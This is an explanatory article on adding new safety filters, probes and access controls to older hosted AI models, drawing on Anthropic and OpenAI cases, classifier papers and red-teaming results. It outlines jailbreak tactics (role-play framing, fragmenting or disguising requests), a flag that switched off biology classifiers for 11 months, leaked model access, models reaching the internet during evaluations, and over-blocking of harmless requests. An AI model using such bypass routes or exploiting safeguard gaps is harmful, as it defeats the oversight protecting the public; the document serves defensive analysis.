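# Extending new safeguards to AI models already in use

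## What does it mean to add a new safeguard to a model already in use?

Companies that develop large AI models usually run several at once, and customers who built products around the earlier ones continue to use them. An older model is one that its developer still serves after releasing a newer one. Developers can still release new versions of older models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. A week later, according to its *Changelog*, it released healthcare versions of four models, two of which (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) came from earlier releases.

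Suppose the developer now finishes a new safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, and the main example here is a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. The developer built and tested the filter for its newest model. Several older models are still in use, with weaker filters or none. Which of them should get the new filter?

A retroactive safeguard is one that a developer adds to a model after its release. Developers have a reason to add one even though any filter blocks some honest customers and an older model may be too weak for the filter to prevent much harm. An attacker blocked on the newest model can otherwise switch to an older one that the developer still offers.

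### How a hosted model reaches its users

The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud partner, and customers never receive a copy. A customer's program sends text to the developer's interface (an API), specifies a model, and gets text back. Along the way, the text passes through other software, some of which doesn't use the weights.

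Businesses that have tuned a product to one model do not want it to change unexpectedly, so developers offer snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a Claude model's name will stay the same for as long as the name exists, and that any updated version will ship under a new name. But Anthropic may still change the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers, and the sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into words, and it warns that these updates occasionally change behavior slightly. A customer who stays on one snapshot can therefore find that a request that used to go through no longer does.

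OpenAI also offers a model name, "chat-latest", that it deliberately switches to newer snapshots. It did so on 7 October and 24 November 2026, and it recommends its named models for production use instead.

How much can the surroundings change what a user gets from the same weights? Quite a lot, on Anthropic's own figures. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five attempts each, under different safeguard settings:

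| Setting | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Approved for defensive work | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Approved for authorized attack testing | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The test had only ten challenges, and a developer ran it on its own product. But the model was the same throughout, so the gap between 0 and 34 comes from the safeguards.

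Anthropic has built products on this separation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Three weeks later, Anthropic trained another classifier and added it to Fable 5. It later also loosened Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless questions.

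Many customers reach a model through cloud resellers such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the same model does not always come with the same protection. AWS's *Available models* lists the Claude models under Anthropic's own names, so customers of that service get the same line-up. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Amazon Bedrock, a separate Amazon service, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic limits its program for security professionals there. A developer that wants to protect an older model has to check every channel through which it sells that model.

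None of this works for an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a better-protected version but cannot add a safeguard to copies people have already downloaded, and nobody has to switch. A stolen copy of a hosted model poses the same problem.

### Four layers of safeguard

In its post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic names four kinds of protection: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Other developers group protections differently, but this list is convenient.

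In refusal training, the developer changes the model's weights so that it declines dangerous requests, so updating this safeguard produces a new snapshot of the model.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It runs while the user waits, so it must be fast. Developers can add one to a model without changing the model's weights.

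Account and access checks apply to the person using the model. A developer can ban an account or offer verified access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. An individual who applies to Anthropic's program needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants to run attack tests must attest to background checks and show evidence of its security work, such as a certificate or a redacted test report.

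Reviewing logs later can catch misuse that the other layers missed. The developer searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse, and because no user is waiting for an answer, it can use slower, more powerful tools. In a 2025 document on its protections, Anthropic described "more powerful offline classifiers" that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. This review cannot block an answer the model has already given. It also requires the developer to store conversations, which some customers pay to avoid.

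### False positives, dual use, jailbreaks and uplift

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. For example, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after launch made the system switch to a weaker model. The same question later got a normal answer.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A developer can set a different margin for each model.

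The deeper difficulty is that much security work is dual use, useful both to defenders and to attackers. A contractor who looks after a small shop's website might ask a model to find the holes in its checkout page. A thief could send the identical request. The classifier has only the text to go on, and the text does not reveal who has permission. Anthropic's answer is to sort requests into four categories:

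- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic expects to block this on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find. Many of these requests go through, although the safety margin still stops a large fraction.
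- Benign use, such as fixing a known bug. Any block here is probably a mistake.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a model that refuses to write a scam email might write one if the user asks for the villain's letter in a stage play. That trick might work only for scam emails. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a new filter probably won't stop all of them, whether it is added to the newest model or an older one.

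Marginal uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools and models already give. Instructions for opening a cheap padlock provide almost none, because they are easy to find online. Uplift depends on the date as well as on the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as severe. If a present-day model found the same flaw, which every scanner now detects, Anthropic would rate the uplift at zero.

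A model that was alarming at its release can become unremarkable a year later because competing models have caught up. A filter on it would then prevent much less harm.

### The developer's options

A developer with a new safeguard and an older model has roughly six things it can do.

- It can extend the safeguard as it stands. The older model gets the same filter at the same setting, and its customers get the same false positives.
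- It can extend a looser version, with a narrower safety margin. This makes sense if the older model is less capable, since a harmful request that slips through then does less damage.
- It can send risky requests to a different, usually less capable, model. This is fallback. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8.
- It can restrict access, so that only verified users reach the model or its riskier abilities. OpenAI does this in its Daybreak program for security work, where one tier opens general-purpose models to approved defenders and another, with separate approval, opens models that OpenAI trained for the purpose.
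- It can retire the model, which may cost less than protecting it.
- It can leave the model alone.

Fallback requires a weaker model that the developer is willing to let answer. For Fable 5, this was an earlier release, Opus 4.8, so the newer product's safety depended partly on Opus 4.8's own protections. Fallback can also leave customers unsure which model they are getting. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes independent testers who could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them, and on one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. When users asked for help with training frontier language models, Anthropic at first degraded the answers without notice. It switched to an open downgrade after users protested.

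Verified access can differ by model generation. Anthropic's program used to cover Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with a single level of access. The three-tier system it introduced in October 2026 starts with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Retiring a model ordinarily takes months, during which people can still use it. In a *Deprecation notice* emailed to developers in 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a set of older models over the following three to six months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a similar schedule for its image models, with notice on 2 June 2026 and removal on 1 December. OpenAI's email gave reliability and a simpler choice of models as the reasons, and did not mention misuse. A developer can act much faster under pressure. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, the day a US export-control order took effect.

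Leaving the model alone is the hardest option to observe, because the developer has nothing to announce. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer decided that an older model needs no new filter or failed to consider the question.

### An early version of the idea

Most of these options appeared in September 2023 in *Deployment corrections*, a report by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report covers what a developer should do when testing before release turns out to have missed something. It describes how tests might overlook an existing danger, and how a model might become more dangerous after release because users connect it to new tools or wrap it in software that lets it act on its own. So an older model can become more useful to an attacker, as well as less, even if its weights don't change.

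Their remedies run from mild to drastic:

1. Limits on users, such as blocking particular people or admitting only an approved list.
2. Limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour.
3. Limits on capability, which include filtering the model's output, shortening the text it can take in, and further training against dangerous answers.
4. Limits on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications.
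5. Shutdown, which can mean anything from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that the developer keep control over access to the model, and they treated this as a precondition for their other recommendations. If a partner company holds the weights, the developer should require it to carry out any correction. They also wanted developers to provide for corrections in customer contracts, and to agree in advance on a substitute for customers whose systems cannot safely stop. Their scheme leaves out open models such as BLOOM and Llama-2, on which they thought restrictions were largely unenforceable. They suggested, however, that cloud companies hosting such models at scale could detect and shut down some harmful uses.

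O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a correction can hurt the developer by breaking customers' products and driving those customers to a less careful competitor. The problem gets worse over time, as more people come to depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that few people depended on either by then. Withdrawing a model that has been on sale for a year would probably disrupt many more people.

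The 2023 report's framework is for emergencies, but developers often add a new filter when nothing has gone wrong with the older model, just because they have learned to build a better one. The report has no procedure for that case. It also treats older models in two different ways. In one example, a developer that discovers someone designing a pathogen moves most users back to the previous generation of model, which it treats as safe to use in the meantime. In another, a developer shuts down a model that has hijacked other users' requests, and doesn't replace it with an earlier model until it has checked whether earlier models could do the same.

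## Which safeguards can be moved to an older model, and how?

The work needed to move a safeguard depends on which part of the system it acts on. An account ban can cover every model at once, while refusal training affects only the model that went through it. Filters fall in between, and some are much easier to move than others.

### Account checks and log review

A developer can check an account before a request reaches any model, so the model needs no modification. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that after Anthropic caught researchers using Claude for potentially dangerous biology, it banned accounts and blocked regional proxy networks, which hide a user's location. It also restricted suspicious accounts to older, less capable models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. This restriction makes the older models' own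 protections more important, because Anthropic is sending them some of its least trusted users. One researcher had already used VPNs to query less restricted models after Claude refused a request about a mosquito-borne virus.

A developer can also apply a stricter filter to particular users instead of a whole model. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety*, the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. It removes the extra sensitivity after a period with few or no violations.

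Log review can be extended to an older model just as easily, because stored conversations are text regardless of which model produced them. Developers can also search conversations from before they knew what to look for. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet.

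Anthropic also uses log review on its less capable models. The cases in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) run from December 2025 through August 2026 and involve Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the newer Fable or Mythos class, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. In one review, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026).

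The weakness of retrospective review is that somebody has to decide to do it. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

### How Anthropic builds a text classifier

All language models take in text and produce text, so a developer can put a classifier that reads only text in front of any of them. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which goes roughly like this:

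1. **Write the rules.** The researchers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A detailed allowed list keeps the classifier from blocking too much.
2. **Generate examples.** A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmless and harmful answers to them. The researchers then have the examples translated, reworded and wrapped in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier meets the same content in many forms.
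3. **Generate attacks.** The researchers give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and ask it to invent new ones. These go into the training data too.
4. **Train the classifiers.** The researchers take existing language models and train them further on the labeled examples. One classifier scores the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop an answer halfway through. Training compares each of these partial scores with the label for the whole answer, and the classifier thereby learns to predict from the first half where the second half is going.
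5. **Set the threshold.** A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks and more honest users.
6. **Red-team the result.** The developer pays people to attack the system and report what gets through.

Sharma and colleagues built two versions, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

The researchers built the first version from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard that same model. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. No jailbreak in the 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.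 But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

The second version was practical. Sharma and colleagues built it from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, lengthened the allowed list and reset the thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. However, human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the first version, so the evidence for the second is weaker.

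The second version shows that classifiers made from one model can guard another, in this case Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). To cover a different danger, the researchers wrote a different constitution and kept most of the method.

### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported how people had beaten the earlier design. Each classifier in that design saw only one side of the conversation. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the question.

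Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. The classifier they already used for requests worked for this, so they didn't need a new training method.

Reading everything this closely takes a lot of compute, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every conversation. It refuses nothing and only passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier, which is slower and more accurate. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the researchers could make that stage very sensitive. In the final system, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

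Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
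| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, text only | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with an activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the last system. They discovered one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

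That is a good result, but the counts are small. If the last system had been exactly as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.75 weaknesses on average, so finding one does not prove an improvement. Bounty participants are also not the strongest attackers. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the text-only two-stage system, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

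The table is relevant to older models because the guarded model changes from row to row. Cunningham and colleagues think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 barely affects their comparison, because the earlier paper found that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifier. If so, a text classifier should protect an older model about as well as the newest one. But this can't be confirmed from the table, because the classifier and the model changed together between those two rows.

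### Activation probes need new training for each model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe, the simple kind that Cunningham and colleagues used, turns them into a score:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights the probe learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the exchange is harmful.

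A probe's weights only make sense for one model. The 700th activation might usually be high for text about toxins in one model and for French verbs in another, and the two models might have different numbers of activations. A developer therefore can't copy a probe from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to an older model. Cunningham and colleagues trained one probe on Sonnet 4 for their experiments and used another that reads Sonnet 4.5's activations in the final system.

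Training a new probe is fairly easy because the examples can be reused. The researchers used the same labeled conversations as for their text classifiers and needed only about a quarter of them. Labels from an existing text classifier gave similar results. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations.

The training needed two adjustments. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score before the conversation ends. If two users start with the same chemistry homework question and one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% for the harmless shared opening. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

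With both adjustments, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a collection of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. This nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The two made different mistakes, so they worked better together. When the probe flags a conversation in the final system, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier.

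To move the 2026 system from Sonnet 4.5 to an older model, a developer can therefore keep the text classifier but must train a new probe, and should then recheck the thresholds and probably the weighting. Alternatively, the developer can use the text-only version that protected Opus 4, which costs about eight times as much to run.

### Refusal training produces a new snapshot

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so customers who stayed on an older model's existing snapshot would not benefit from it. To protect everyone, the developer would have to retire that snapshot or redirect its traffic to the retrained one. If Anthropic redirected traffic, it would break its promise to keep the weights behind a model's name fixed.

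How much does a developer lose by leaving refusal training out? Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the prompts that their red-teamers had written and ran them against the same model with different protections:

- With no safety training at all, about 16% of the attacks succeeded.
- Refusal training lowered this to about 14%.
- Adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%.
- Adding a classifier on answers as well lowered it to 0.5%.

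On these figures, refusal training, the hardest layer to move, contributed the least. But the prompts came from people trying to get past a classifier, who often reworded a dangerous question until it looked innocent. The researchers think this is why even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The test is also weak evidence about careless or unskilled people who ask for something dangerous in plain words, where refusal training should help most. A developer that can add only classifiers to an older model probably loses little protection against skilled attackers.

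### Why a tested safeguard needs another test

If text classifiers work in front of any model, why not copy the file and move on?

A classifier that checks answers may be less accurate on an older model, because it learned from examples that particular models wrote. The older model may give shorter answers or lay out a procedure differently, so its answers could score lower or higher than equally dangerous ones from the newest model. A classifier that reads only requests is less affected, because the user writes those.

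The damage a leak does also depends on the model's skill. Jailbreaks often make answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. A weaker model starts from a lower level, so an attacker who gets past its filter may end up with nothing useful. The scoring in both papers doesn't reflect this difference. It counts an attack as a success if the answer has half the detail that an unprotected model would give, even if the unprotected model's answer is so poor that half of it would be of little use to an attacker.

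The right threshold therefore depends on what the model can do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 lighter biology safeguards because, as The Indian Express reports, it judged them unable to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research. Anthropic's report, quoted in The Western Journal, describes those safeguards as "directed mostly at preventing access to content that might uplift novices" in recreating known weapons. Fable 5's classifiers also block dual-use research. With Fable 5's settings, Sonnet 4.5 would refuse many scientists whose questions Anthropic had decided it could safely answer.

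However, that decision rests on tests Anthropic ran in 2025, and users have since had time to connect the same models to better tools. A developer that wants to keep a looser threshold on an older model should probably check that the reason for it still holds.

Changing what a classifier blocks can require retraining it, not just adjusting its threshold. Anthropic spent several weeks narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked inside and outside experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. Biology-related fallbacks, in which blocked questions go to Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less useful to someone building a weapon. For an older model,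 the developer would have to find an even weaker model to answer blocked questions, or refuse them outright.

Anthropic already tests a new model separately when a more capable one is on the market, instead of relying only on the stronger model's results. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but still assessed its chemical and biological risks. It also found that Sonnet 5's alignment risk was very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

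An advantage of older models is that developers can test new filters on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores conversations without affecting them. A developer can do the same with any model already in use to learn how many honest customers a new filter would block, but can't do so with a model it hasn't released.

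The connection between the filter and the model also needs testing. In the 2025 red-teaming, an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had worked correctly.

### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) disclosed a much larger failure of this kind. Anthropic first released models with biology classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not cover any conversations on its human-feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to the models and rate their answers.

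*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor, and it thinks someone planning an attack could probably have been hired.

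The cause was a software flag that Anthropic meant for internal use only. The flag switched off blocking for any traffic that carried it. It also switched off logging, so the traffic never reached the people and systems that review suspicious conversations. For 11 months, staff watching for alerts would have been unable to tell whether the filter was off or there was no misuse to catch.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and it had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the workers had written and flag harmful biology. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* sets out the results:

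- Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 exchanges as high risk.
- Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- Another 378 came from exercises in which people were attacking the model on purpose.
- That left 62. Anthropic's staff read all of them, along with a sample of 30 from the exercises.

They found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations that could have been dual use.

This is somewhat reassuring, but a search by a language model can miss things, and someone who carefully disguised a request from a filter might have hidden it from Sonnet 5 too. Clubic reports that Anthropic still raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible, and concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely.

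thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about. He writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would give a good chance that they had literally gone around them, with no jailbreak involved. The same report contains a smaller example. In April 2026, workers at a data-labeling contractor exploited a flaw to get an access key for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but it heard from an outsider.

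Both cases involved contractors, not ordinary customers, and neither involved a retroactive safeguard. Still, the first shows how a filter can pass its tests and then not run on part of a model's traffic. This risk is probably greater for an older model, because by the time a new filter is ready, the model may be accessible through routes that nobody has looked at for a year, such as reseller platforms, rating tools and internal research accounts. A developer could check for gaps by sending a known test request along every route and confirming that the system blocks it and records the block. If Anthropic had done this on its feedback platforms in May 2025, it would probably have found the flag at once.

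Anthropic has started to address part of the problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

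## Which older models have received later safeguards?

Developers usually describe a safeguard in the launch post for the model that has it. To find out whether other models still on sale have it too, readers have to piece together information from help pages, risk reports and lists of eligible models. The table gives the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. "Extended" means the developer added the safeguard to a model it had already released. "Not stated" means the developer's public statements don't make clear whether it did.

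| Safeguard | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: cyber blocks (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Present from release |
| Anthropic: cyber blocks | Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Present, but these models are newer than the safeguard |
| Anthropic: cyber blocks | Opus 4.6 | Not stated, although users reported blocks |
| Anthropic: cyber blocks | Opus 3, Haiku 4.5 | Not stated |
| Anthropic: biology classifiers (May 2025) | Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Present from release |
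| Anthropic: biology classifiers | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Probably not extended |
| Anthropic: child-safety enforcement | All Claude model families | Covers all of them |
| Anthropic: ban on explicit content | Opus 4.6 | Not stated whether Anthropic has fixed a reported failure |
| OpenAI: routing of sensitive chats (September 2025) | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Extended |
| OpenAI: routing of suspected cyber misuse (February 2026) | GPT-5.2 | Not extended, since GPT-5.2 received the rerouted requests |
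| OpenAI: monitoring of tool use (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Required in training and evaluation; not stated for customers' use |
| OpenAI: monitoring of tool use | Models less capable than Sol | Not required |

### Anthropic's cyber blocks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. It had just given a group of technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking, and it hoped to release models of that class more widely. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic prepared for that wider release by first testing new safeguards on Opus 4.7 that automatically block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. A mistake would presumably do less damage on Opus 4.7 than on a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic could learn from customers' use in the meantime.

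Anthropic tried its safeguard on a weaker model before a stronger one, but the weaker model was also new, so Anthropic could run the test without changing anything for customers of earlier models.

Anthropic's earlier verification program offered exemptions from cyber blocks for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 as well as Opus 4.7, so these later models had the blocks too. Fable 5 had a stricter set.

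Opus 4.6 is the most interesting case because it came out only ten weeks before Opus 4.7. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, reported that Anthropic promoted Opus 4.6 at launch for its skill at finding the kinds of software flaws behind major cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 cost the same per token as Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 can split the same input into up to 35% more tokens. If Opus 4.6 lacked the new blocks, a customer blocked on Opus 4.7 could have switched to a capable alternative and perhaps paid less.

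Did it lack them? The evidence points both ways:

- In its February launch announcement, Anthropic described six new probes for detecting cyber misuse of Opus 4.6, and warned that it might start blocking requests in real time.
- Users reported cyber blocks on Opus 4.6 from late February, about three weeks after its release.
- In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described blocks on "Claude Opus and Sonnet models", with no version numbers. Taken literally, this includes Opus 4.6. It also includes Opus 3, a model from 2024.
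- The list of models covered by the exemption program did not include Opus 4.6.

The exemption may be missing because Opus 4.6 had no blocks, so security professionals didn't need one. Or Opus 4.6 may have had blocks that Anthropic offered no way to loosen, which would have pushed professionals toward newer models. The user reports support the second explanation, but they are weak evidence because someone who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from a cyber filter, a different filter or the model's own training. Anthropic could settle the matter by adding version numbers to its help page.

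If the reports are right, Anthropic started blocking requests to Opus 4.6 after people had already been using it for weeks. This would be a retroactive safeguard, but Opus 4.6 was still the newest Opus model in February, so it would not show that Anthropic adds safeguards to models it has replaced. The same is true of the classifier it added to Fable 5 three weeks after release.

The July help page applied only to Opus and Sonnet models. It left out Haiku, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, but that doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 had no cyber blocks, because the page also left out Fable 5, which had the strictest ones.

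Anthropic could not have given Opus 4.6 everything that protected Opus 4.7. Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* reports that Anthropic tried to limit Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training. Bathgate could not remember another developer doing this to a leading model. He also doubted that blocks alone would be enough, since attackers sometimes find ways past them. Any reduction in skill is part of Opus 4.7's weights, so Opus 4.6 would keep whatever it had learned, even behind an identical filter. A jailbreak of the older model might therefore be more useful to an attacker than Anthropic's ranking of the two models suggests. How much more useful depends on how well the training worked.

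When Anthropic replaced the exemption program in October 2026, it let existing members keep using earlier models under their old terms, including the old security requirements.

### Anthropic's biology classifiers

The record is clearer for biology because Anthropic tied the safeguards to a published rating, the AI Safety Level (ASL) it assigned to its models. A higher level required stronger protections. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, and Constantin dates the first models with biology classifiers to the same month.

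Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but under the lower ASL-2. Although the classifiers were ready, it chose to require them only for Opus 4, the more capable model. In October 2025, five months after the safeguards came into use, it released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 as well, so being newer than a safeguard did not guarantee that a model would get it.

More capable models continued to receive the stronger protections. Sonnet 4.5 had biology classifiers, and thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections.

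In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic still treated ASL-2 and ASL-3 models separately. It listed real-time classifier guards, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty program as measures for ASL-3 models, and described the measures for ASL-2 models under another heading. Because of this separation, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 probably never got the same classifiers, although Anthropic could have added some protection without changing their rating.

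Anthropic had the technology to cover the ASL-2 models, since it had already used its text classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older than any model in the ASL-3 group. If it didn't cover them, it must have decided that they didn't need the protection or that the protection wasn't worth the false positives.

That decision also affects the suspicious accounts that Anthropic restricted to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both ASL-2 models. Anthropic seems to have relied on the models' limited skill to keep those users from learning much.

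### Child safety and explicit content

Anthropic enforces its rule against sexual harm to children across "all Claude model families", with no cut-off for older models. Its measures are warnings, changes to the prompt, and account restrictions or bans. When a customer reaches Claude through another company's platform, Anthropic coordinates with that company.

None of these measures requires new weights. The decision is also easier because no model, however capable, should help someone sexually exploit a child, so the developer could not reasonably drop the rule for a weaker generation.

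The situation is different for explicit content in general, which Anthropic's usage rules forbid. In August 2026, the press reported a researcher's findings on several older Claude models. The main result, according to Scott in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, was that Opus 4.6 produced explicit content in response to 10 out of 10 direct requests, without any jailbreak. The researcher then used a series of messages to push the model further.

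Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) names Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 as models that Anthropic still offered through its API. Two were also sold through Microsoft's Azure Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. Begeek raises the risk to minors and says the models' age is no excuse, since so many services still use them.

Both accounts are secondhand, and ten requests is a small test. The result also depends on the wording of the requests and on any instructions the tester gave the model beforehand. Still, ten failures in ten attempts would be unlikely if the model usually refused such requests. If it refused half the time, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

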